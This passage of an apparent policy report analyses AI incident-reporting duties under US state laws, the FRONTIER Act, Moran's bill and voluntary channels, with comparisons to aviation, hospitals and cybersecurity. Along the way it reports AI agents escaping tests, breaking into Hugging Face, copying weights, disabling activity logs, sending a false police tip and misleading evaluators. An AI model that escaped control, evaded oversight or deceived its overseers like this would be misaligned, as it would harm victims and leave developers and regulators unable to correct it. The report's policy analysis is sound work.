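| Illinois | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| European Union | Probably no report | Report by Saturday, if the Act covers the unreleased model |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report by the following Monday | Report by the following Monday |
| FRONTIER Act | Report by Thursday, but only if this is a "loss of control" | Report by Thursday |

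The developer lost control of the agent in any ordinary sense, and in the second version it also lost control of the weights. But California's SB 53 counts either loss as an incident only if it results in death or injury, and nobody was injured. The law's deception trigger doesn't apply because the agent deceived nobody.

The duty to report is less certain in the EU. Reading public web pages caused none of the four harms and is hard to call a serious cybersecurity breach, although the agent did get past the company's own security. Copying the weights fits the Commission's guidelines almost word for word, but this model isn't on the EU market, which gives the company an excuse not to report. That excuse would be much weaker if the model were a new version of a product already on sale there.

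Moran's bill covers both versions because an agent that gets into a system without authorisation has undermined human control, whatever it does next. The developer could avoid reporting the first version only if it had designed the test to induce the agent to break out and met the other conditions of the evaluation exception, so a software-repair test wouldn't qualify.

California may soon change its reporting rules. Executive Order N-9-26 requires a state agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring reports of several kinds of events even if they cause no harm, including a model circumventing its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. Under that proposal, both versions of the hypothetical event would be reportable.

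Its other proposals address weaknesses that the federal bills share. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking, and preserve evidence for five years. The state could compel testimony about an incident and order the developer to investigate specific questions. The duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, even those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as the small distilled models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

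### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at all three state laws, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to report incidents.

The word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. It could mean any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose, and most of SB 53's reporting rules would then no longer apply. It could also mean only obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes. California could then keep enforcing its present duty but couldn't improve it, even though its governor has ordered officials to revise the definition it uses. The word "enforce" favours the first reading, since a state can enforce only a law it already has, but a court wouldn't have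 to follow the sponsors' summary.

The bill would also bar states from requiring many kinds of report that it would not itself require. The ban covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size, along with any "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. If a small model, far below the federal computing threshold, helped someone attack a water company, its developer would not have to report the incident to Commerce, and no state could pass a law aimed at AI developers that required a report. The same would be true of near misses.

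States would keep some room. They could still:

- enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as data-breach notification laws
- regulate businesses that use someone else's model, which could include requiring a bank to report an incident involving its AI agent
- set terms for their own purchases, so California could probably demand incident reports from any developer that sells to state agencies

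California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably also survive, because the federal bill bars state rules on reporting "by a developer", not by employees. The federal bill itself does not protect employees against retaliation.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal reporting. Its ban on state duties has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to open the channel through which developers file. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, state duties could lapse that day and the federal channel might not open until 28 August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of this kind of gap in June, while criticising a proposed federal framework that would have displaced state law before the government had built a replacement. Congress could easily close the gap by letting each state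 duty continue until Commerce certifies that its channel works.

All of this concerns the July text. The updated version from November would reportedly leave stronger state laws alone.

Moran's bill would leave SB 53 and the other state laws in force, so a developer might have to file with Commerce and three states. But the bill also limits how states may disclose and use a federal report, so a developer that had sent the same facts to Commerce and California could argue that California's attorney general could no longer act on them. The bill's exception for independently obtained information should defeat that argument, since California got its copy under its own law. Congress could prevent a lawsuit by adding a sentence to the bill that confirms this.

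### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

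Anthropic's draft bill made much the same trade-off on incident reporting as the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that the two handled state law similarly for the most part, with both overriding SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It didn't let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened those rules. Hashim considered the draft's provisions on containment failures and on AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

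Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any preemption in AI safety should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that Congress should override the states only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said a common federal standard makes sense for incident reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that the draft did not contain a very strong standard. That objection seems right, so the draft did not meet Cimino's own condition for overriding the states.

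Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause. On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the preemption language had been too broad and that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). If he means this to include incident reporting, Anthropic would now accept states requiring more than Commerce does, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's case for a common standard. The company has not yet published a revised clause that would show whether incident reporting is included.

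### One standard or several

The practical argument for a single standard is strongest in the first days after a serious accident. From January 2027, a developer whose model had caused a death might owe reports to one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and one in Brussels. Adding Commerce would bring the total to six offices. The same few engineers would have to help meet several different deadlines while trying to contain the model. Each extra copy of a report also gives attackers another chance to steal a description of an unrepaired weakness. A state emergency agency is poorly placed to respond when a foreign intelligence service has taken a model's weights.

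For now, the burden is smaller than one might expect from the number of offices, because the three states ask for the same four items and one short document would nearly satisfy all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a de facto national standard. The sponsors' fear of a patchwork concerns the future, when California may adopt a much wider definition and other states may write their own.

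Replacing the current state duties with the FRONTIER Act's would produce more reports, because the state duties are narrow and the Act covers stolen weights and loss of control even when no one has been injured. But the country would lose states' ability to respond to unforeseen incidents, which is the best reason to keep state duties. California ordered a revision within months of the Hugging Face intrusion, while Congress has yet to pass its first reporting law. States are also a backup if Commerce loses interest, which is a realistic worry because it abandoned a 2024 rule and its testing centre is in turmoil.

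In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the sponsors' June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. The July bill displaces less state law, so his verdict may not apply to it. It still trades state laws for a federal framework, but incident reporting can avoid most of that trade-off. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. With that approval, a developer could satisfy both governments with one filing.

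Congress could make that arrangement compulsory by requiring every state to accept the federal form and deadline for any incident that federal law covers, while leaving states free to require reports of other incidents. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork but would still have to track which other incidents each state requires them to report. That burden seems modest for companies that spend billions on training, and small companies could be exempted from it.

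### If the federal duty fails and the ban survives

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Federal courts normally remove only the invalid part of a statute, provided the rest can work alone and Congress would apparently have wanted to keep it. If a developer persuaded a court that the reporting duty unconstitutionally compels speech, the court could strike down the duty but leave the ban on state duties in place. No government in the United States could then require an incident report under a law aimed at AI developers.

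Such a ruling is unlikely. Companies have had some success using this argument against laws that make them publish statements on controversial subjects, but a requirement to send a regulator a confidential factual report is much easier to defend. A court might decide that Congress would not have wanted the ban without the duty.

The same result could occur without a lawsuit. If Commerce raised the computing threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 would no longer have to report to Commerce, but the states still couldn't require it to report, because the ban applies to developers of every size. The same could happen if Commerce failed to open the reporting channel on time.

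One sentence could deal with all of these cases by letting a state enforce its own reporting duty for any developer or incident that an operating federal duty does not cover. Supporters of a national standard would lose very little by agreeing, since the federal duty would still be the only one wherever it was operating.

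## Voluntary incident sharing among developers and with government

Without a federal reporting law, the Commerce Department depends on what companies, victims and other agencies choose to tell it about dangerous AI incidents. Companies share a good deal voluntarily, but they can do so through a private warning to competitors, a message to a federal agency or a public report, and doing one doesn't oblige them to do the others. For example, if an AI agent switched off its activity log, its developer could warn five competitors the next day and never tell Commerce. Outsiders also compile public databases of AI incidents, mostly from news stories.

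### Warnings between developers

The best-known private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in frontier models or their safeguards, such as a *jailbreak* (a way to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions)
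- threats, such as attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The members share this information in confidence, which suits problems that other developers can fix and officials can't. For example, any developer using the same misconfigured exercises as Anthropic would have wanted to know at once, and its engineers could have checked the internet connection within the hour. An official at Commerce would first have had to identify the supplier's customers.

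The arrangement has limits as a substitute for reporting. The six signatories didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Confidentiality also makes the results hard to judge, because the Forum doesn't appear to have published how many warnings its members exchange or how they responded.

Members also compete with each other, so they have reasons to withhold some of the most important information. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on AI-assisted research to avoid helping other developers, so it is unlikely to send them that evidence directly. Private warnings probably work best for jailbreaks and attacks by outsiders, because these threaten every member and describing them reveals little about how anyone trains a model.

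Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it can treat exchanges of sensitive information between competitors as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, while it remains in force, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would probably cover a description of how an agent got past a firewall, but it might not cover how a model misled its evaluators, which other developers would want to know just as much.

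The events of summer 2026 tested private sharing among developers. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet, but it isn't public whether OpenAI warned the other members in June. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic published its first three incidents nine days later. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October, Google and Meta had also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The order of events suggests that public news of one incident prompted other companies to look for their own. A private warning in June might have prompted them to look weeks earlier.

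In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines. Google and Meta, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. The US government did not sign either, so the Call does not entitle Commerce to receive alerts.

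### What the October guidance recommends

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the most detailed voluntary arrangement with the government. It lists ten practices in five stages. The last stage, "Report", includes three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

Affected parties come first on that list, but neither House bill would require developers to notify them. A company following the guidance would have contacted the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip, whether or not it was serious enough to report to the federal government.

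The agencies also advise developers to create a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents to them, and to practise reporting in drills. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, but didn't publicly say whose agent was responsible. If every large developer had a staffed channel for such reports, a victim could ask all of them on the first day, and at least one would know where to look in its records.

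According to Hoefer, companies can use the guidance's channels to tell the three agencies about near misses as well as incidents. This covers more than either bill because it includes near misses that a company's own safeguards stopped, such as an exposed password that a nightly scan finds in time.

A company can ignore all of these practices without breaking any law. The agencies call them voluntary, and their strongest wording is "strongly encourage" (NSA, 2026). NSA's press release describes a control incident as involving actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance it announces counts an incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. An engineer who had read only the release could reasonably conclude that an agent that disabled its log in a laboratory had not caused a control incident. A regulator would eventually correct that reading in a mandatory system, but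 in a voluntary one the company doesn't send a report, and nobody at NSA learns that the release caused confusion.

NSA's release also addresses a broader audience than the guidance, urging every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says the practices "may also apply" to deployers. The broader audience would be better for incident reporting, because deployers may be the first to notice a problem. But a deployer such as a bank would need to know what to send to its supplier and what to send to the government, and who should do what is still unsettled.

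NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises an internal report, IR 8621, on a 14 May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. They discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The areas identified for future work include sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

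In November 2026, NIST still listed information sharing as something to work on, two weeks after it had helped publish guidance telling companies to notify the government. An agency can accept reports before it knows how to distribute them, but a developer deciding whether to send a candid account would want to know who else will read it and whether it will get anything useful in return.

### An instruction without a statute

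The White House had described disclosure in much stronger terms a week before the guidance appeared. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force said that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan, who cites Axios. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week, the task force's four leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan.

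A developer could therefore read one week that it had to report incidents and the next that reporting was voluntary. Legally, the second statement is much closer to the truth. Federal officials can impose a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives them the power, and invoking national security isn't enough by itself. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress, even though he argued that the Korean War required it. Requiring incident reports is far milder than seizing a mill, but it also needs a legal basis.

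The Paperwork Reduction Act also makes the instruction harder to enforce. Under the Act, the government generally can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request for information sent to ten or more people or companies unless the White House budget office has approved the request and given it a control number. An instruction to every AI company would probably need that approval. Commerce could create a binding duty under an existing statute, as it tried to do in 2024, but it would have to write a rule. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

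In practice, though, a large developer would be unwise to treat the instruction as optional, because the government buys AI services, controls exports and can start investigations. In June it used export law to force Anthropic to deactivate two models, so the company has good reason to take a White House warning seriously even if no judge would enforce it. A company that depends on federal contracts could lose more by displeasing the government than by paying a $2 million penalty.

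This kind of pressure can reach only companies whose incidents come to light. The task force issued its instruction after Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications. If officials respond to disclosures by threatening consequences for lateness, other companies may learn to keep quiet, particularly about incidents that are already months old. The administration seems to have recognised this problem by November, since it had begun to discuss relief from liability.

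Reporting voluntarily also exposes a company to a legal risk that it can avoid by not reporting. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even in a voluntary report. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say little, or to wait until it is certain of every fact, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

The task force wants companies to report incidents "immediately", Hoefer writes, but a company can't comply unless it knows which events count. Any moderately popular model faces constant jailbreak attempts, and reporting each one immediately would be absurd. The White House gave the job of choosing a threshold to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the task force's four leaders.

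### Michael's reporting system

Michael's system should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan.

This system and the October guidance cover overlapping but different sets of incidents. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to get attack instructions from a model, Michael's system would cover it, but it isn't a control incident under the guidance because an adversary directed the model. If an agent ignores its instructions and spends the company's money, that is plainly a control incident, but Michael's system would cover it only under "other problems", if at all. If an intruder's hidden instructions lead an agent to steal data and the agent then goes further than the intruder asked, the company might have to report the incident under both the system and the guidance, and could end up writing to the Pentagon, NIST, NSA and CISA.

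Michael reported progress on 12 November, but no standard seems to have been published by early December. The task force has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the task force's charter was adopted, so the period ends around 12 February 2027.

The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, whose topics will include "model control and accountability". The report could recommend a statutory duty to report incidents, or it could recommend leaving reporting to Michael's system. The new Congress will be sitting by the time the 120 days end. The choice matters less for the first few incident reports than for those under a later administration, which could close an office at the Pentagon without anyone's approval.

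### The accord and its December deadlines

Most of the leading US developers have also made promises to the White House. In September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with AI chief executives, which he has called "morally binding" but which is not legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting a Semafor story, lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on that list.

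On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. According to the quoted story, the companies must hire external safety auditors by the end of December and have accepted deadlines for establishing internal controls for model safety. The story does not name incident reporting as a goal. Incident reporting could be one of the unnamed goals, or the companies could treat it as part of their internal controls, but there is no good evidence yet that any signatory has agreed to a date for reporting incidents.

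Deadlines work better for hiring auditors than for reporting incidents. On 1 January, anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will be embarrassed. But if a company promised to report every serious incident within three days and then reported none, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken its promise or had no serious incidents to report.

An outside auditor with access to a company's logs might find an incident that the company missed, or one that it found but didn't disclose. But if the contract lets the auditor speak only to the client, Commerce will be no better informed. The White House could ask the signatories to let their auditors alert the government, as the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to do. It would have to ask soon, because the companies must hire the auditors this month.

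A voluntary promise can gain some legal force if a company makes it publicly. Suppose a developer advertises that it reports every serious incident to the government, and an employee later reveals that it concealed three. The Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company had deceived its customers, though the Commission would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to them. Companies can avoid this risk by promising less, which gives them a reason to prefer vague commitments, such as working with the government "as appropriate".

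### What companies publish

The most detailed public information about recent incidents has come from company reports. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic included far more than the three items the FRONTIER Act would require in a report.

When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which incidents to disclose, when to disclose them and how to describe them. Anthropic's October report confirmed several incidents without naming the affected systems, Aydogan notes, and a State Department official, rather than Anthropic, gave the number of visa applications and the months in which the model filed them. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after announcing its involvement. Both companies may have had good reasons, such as sparing a victim embarrassment or getting the facts right, but readers can't tell whether a company left something out for reasons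 like these or because it suited the company.

Developers also publish *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe how it behaved in tests. A system card can reveal a bad tendency before it causes an incident, and a series of them shows whether the tendency is growing. Their main weakness is that developers write them for launches, so a card can't describe what happens afterwards, and a model that never launches normally doesn't get one. For example, the public would have had no system card to check for warning signs about the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

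Publishing an incident report lets outsiders check it, which confidential channels do not. Hugging Face published its own analysis of the July attack, so outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's. If OpenAI had sent its account only to Commerce, an official might never have noticed any disagreement between the two.

### Databases of public reports

Two public databases collect AI incidents from many sources. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, holds well over 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review submissions and group reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories from around the world. The OECD separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly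 cause harm.

Both include many incidents that the House bills leave out, such as deepfakes, driverless car crashes and unfair decisions by small models far below any computing threshold. For a regulator interested in everyday harm, that breadth is more useful than another report from a frontier developer.

Both databases are much weaker for dangerous behaviour inside an AI company, because they depend on somebody publishing the story first. If Anthropic's October report was the first public account of the false police tip, neither database could have recorded the tip until 83 days after the model sent it. If an agent disables a log and an engineer catches it the next morning, the incident will never appear in either database unless the company or an employee makes it public.

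Their totals are also hard to interpret. Suppose the number of recorded AI escapes rises from two one year to 20 the next. There may have been ten times as many escapes, or journalists may have become interested after the Hugging Face incident, or companies may have started searching old records, as Anthropic did. An official who treated the totals as a measure of risk could conclude that the company most open about its incidents was the most dangerous.

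The databases and a reporting law could complement each other. Commerce could compare its confidential reports with the public record and ask a developer about any event that appeared in the news but not in its files. This check would cost little and give the department its first rough estimate of how much companies leave out.

### Voluntary channels beside the two bills

The table compares the voluntary channels with the reporting duties that Congress has yet to pass.

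| Channel | What counts | Timing | Recipient | Main gap | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members decide | Other members | Non-members; commercially sensitive findings | Perhaps less help from other members |
| October guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Companies decide | Affected parties, three agencies and the public | Companies that don't adopt it | None in law |
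| Super Intelligence Force's instruction | Incidents involving a company's models, not yet closely defined | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through Michael's planned system | Incidents that officials don't hear about elsewhere | Political and commercial pressure |
| Company reports and system cards | Whatever the company selects | When the company is ready, or at a launch | Everyone | Unflattering cases; unreleased models | Damage to reputation if the story comes out |
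| Public databases | Harm and hazards in published reports | After publication | Everyone | Anything that stays inside a company | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Seven categories | 7 days at most | Commerce | Undesignated models; exempt test results | Up to $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Four triggers | 72 hours | Commerce | Near misses; most dangerous behaviour, on a narrow reading of "loss of control" | Up to $1 million a day |

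The last column shows the clearest difference. A company that doesn't share an incident under a voluntary arrangement has usually done nothing wrong, so an official has no grounds for asking why. Under either bill, failing to report a reportable incident would be illegal, and Commerce or the Attorney General could investigate.

Completeness is harder to compare. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. But their worry is largely about poor monitoring, and no law can make a company report an escape it never noticed. A legal duty would add the incidents that companies know about but don't disclose, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are.

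The voluntary guidance has better definitions than the FRONTIER Act. It defines a control incident and invites reports of near misses, and the agencies can improve its wording without a vote in Congress or a formal rulemaking. They can define incidents broadly because no company faces a fine for misreading a definition. A statute that imposes penalties has to be more precise, and its drafters tend to leave out anything they can't describe exactly.

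For this reason, a law should add to the voluntary channels instead of replacing them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, recommends a hybrid system in which companies must report certain incidents promptly to an independent outside body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also examines mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together, using nine case studies of safety-critical industries. In a hybrid system for frontier AI, a developer would have to report stolen weights or an escaped agent, and could choose to report an exposed password that its own scan had caught.

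Moran's bill could accidentally discourage developers from voluntarily reporting near misses. The bill limits how reports filed under it can be used, but those limits might not cover reports it doesn't require. A company could then be safer telling Commerce about a disaster than about a mistake it had already fixed. Congress could prevent this by extending the same protection to voluntary reports made in good faith.

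## Evidence on mandatory and voluntary reporting

Nobody has measured whether AI developers disclose more when the law requires it than when they are simply asked. In other fields, legal duties seem to improve reporting of serious events that an organisation has already noticed, while protected voluntary systems collect many reports of close calls. Neither approach uncovers many events that nobody noticed.

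AI's own record is too short to settle whether mandatory or voluntary reporting works better. Officials in California, the only state with a reporting duty in force, said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. This is evidence about California's definition more than about reporting duties in general. Outsiders also can't see confidential reports, so a duty could work well without their knowing.

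### Aviation

Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, which roughly means an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft. They must also report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely. But a crashed airliner is almost impossible to hide, so good compliance by airlines is weak evidence that AI developers would report an incident that only five employees know about.

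On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

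The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976, because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worries them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and alert whoever can fix the hazard.

People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets the conditions in NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

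- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews might misread in bad weather.

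Legal protection probably accounts for some of this volume. Air traffic controllers used to file about 1% of the system's reports. After the FAA opened a protected reporting programme for them, their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Officials said the reports also became more candid and detailed. The comparison has no control group, though. NASA counts copies of reports filed under the new programme, and nearly all of them came through a website, so convenience may explain part of the increase.

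Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of safety. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of them, that some people file to reduce their own blame, and that many never file. Comparisons with flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The number of reports received fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded flights and not because flying became that much safer. The FAA therefore recommends using the reports to find hazards but generally not to measure trends.

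The most important lesson for AI is that NASA's system operates alongside the duty to report accidents. It offers no immunity for accidents, so its record isn't evidence that voluntary reporting would work alone. It also protects individuals who fear for their licences, whereas the AI bills concern companies. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer match. It is one of several programs that offer airlines or their staff a regulatory incentive to report, according to NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*. An airline that promptly discloses a violation and fixes it can generally avoid a fine. Airlines find this attractive partly because an FAA inspector might find the violation anyway, but AI developers have no comparable inspectors.

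A pilot is also hard to identify among 10,000 reports a month, but there are too few AI developers for anonymity to protect them. Their protection would have to come mainly from limits on how officials and courts use a report, such as those in Moran's bill.

### Hospitals

To find out how many events a reporting system misses, someone has to count them independently. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then examined 420 cases and identified 302 harmful events. The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events their reporting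 systems had captured.

A total of 189 hospitals answered questions about 293 events. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the events, or 14%. They had reported two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since hospitals had to trace reports from two years earlier and may have withheld some for fear of liability.

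Hospital administrators thought that staff probably hadn't recognised 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the complication was common. Concealment therefore doesn't seem to have been the main reason events went unreported. Staff had reported every patient fall, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and visible, so it is easier to notice than an infection that develops over days. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report internally.

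The inspector general repeated the study with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals had not captured 49% of the harm events, and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The 49% isn't directly comparable with the much higher figure from 2012, because the later study also counted events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals said that staff had regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

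HHS OIG's companion study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, contains the closest thing to a direct test of mandatory reporting. It checked which of the 94 events definitely captured by hospitals were reported to outside bodies.

| Events the hospital had captured | Number | Reported outside the hospital | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal or state rules required a report | 15 | 5 | 33% |
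| No rule required a report | 79 | 7 | 9% |

Hospitals in the study were nearly four times as likely to report an event when the law required it. If the requirement made no difference and the events were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But some events may have come from the same hospital, and the events covered by the rules were probably more serious to begin with. The study is better evidence that a legal requirement isn't enough to ensure reporting, because hospitals failed to report ten of the 15 events that they knew about and had to report.

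AI developers have one advantage over hospitals because their agents leave logs that software can search. But engineers who see models take small shortcuts every day may make the same mistake as the nurses, and come to treat a serious evasion of oversight as a normal side effect of training. A published list of examples would help, and the inspector general recommended one for hospitals in 2012.

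### Cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made sharing voluntary, and the Department of Homeland Security built an automated system for companies and agencies to exchange technical details of attacks. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed the drop largely to one federal agency that stopped contributing. A voluntary system for AI would be at least as fragile, because there are so few developers that losing one could remove a large share of the information.

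Sharing an indicator, such as an attacker's internet address, is also much easier than admitting to a successful attack. The FBI got a rare independent count of victims when it secretly entered the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and watched it for months before shutting it down in January 2023. The bureau's director said only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. A company whose own model had attacked someone would have more to be ashamed of than these victims did.

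SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links Congress's 2022 reporting mandate to concerns raised by the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence entered federal agencies' systems through widely used software. The government learned of it in December 2020 because FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, chose to disclose it. The case supports arguments for both voluntary and mandatory reporting, since voluntary disclosure worked but depended on one company's decision. When criminals forced the Colonial fuel pipeline to shut down in 2021, the company told the FBI but didn't contact CISA, the agency responsible for helping other operators protect themselves.

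The 2022 law (CIRCIA) would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so the law has produced no evidence on whether mandatory reporting improves the information companies provide.

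Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. A duty to report AI incidents should be easier to settle because it would cover a handful of companies instead of the roughly 316,000 organisations that CISA estimated its rule would affect. Meanwhile, CISA has tried to make voluntary reports more useful. In November it introduced a form for describing attacks in standard terms, so that analysts can recognise when several incidents belong to one campaign. Commerce could introduce a similar form for control incidents without waiting for Congress.

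### Driverless cars

The driverless car industry resembles the frontier AI industry more closely than hospitals do, because a fairly small number of technology companies run automated systems that record their own actions. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving fully automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them. Because the agency used its existing powers, it was publishing data within a year.

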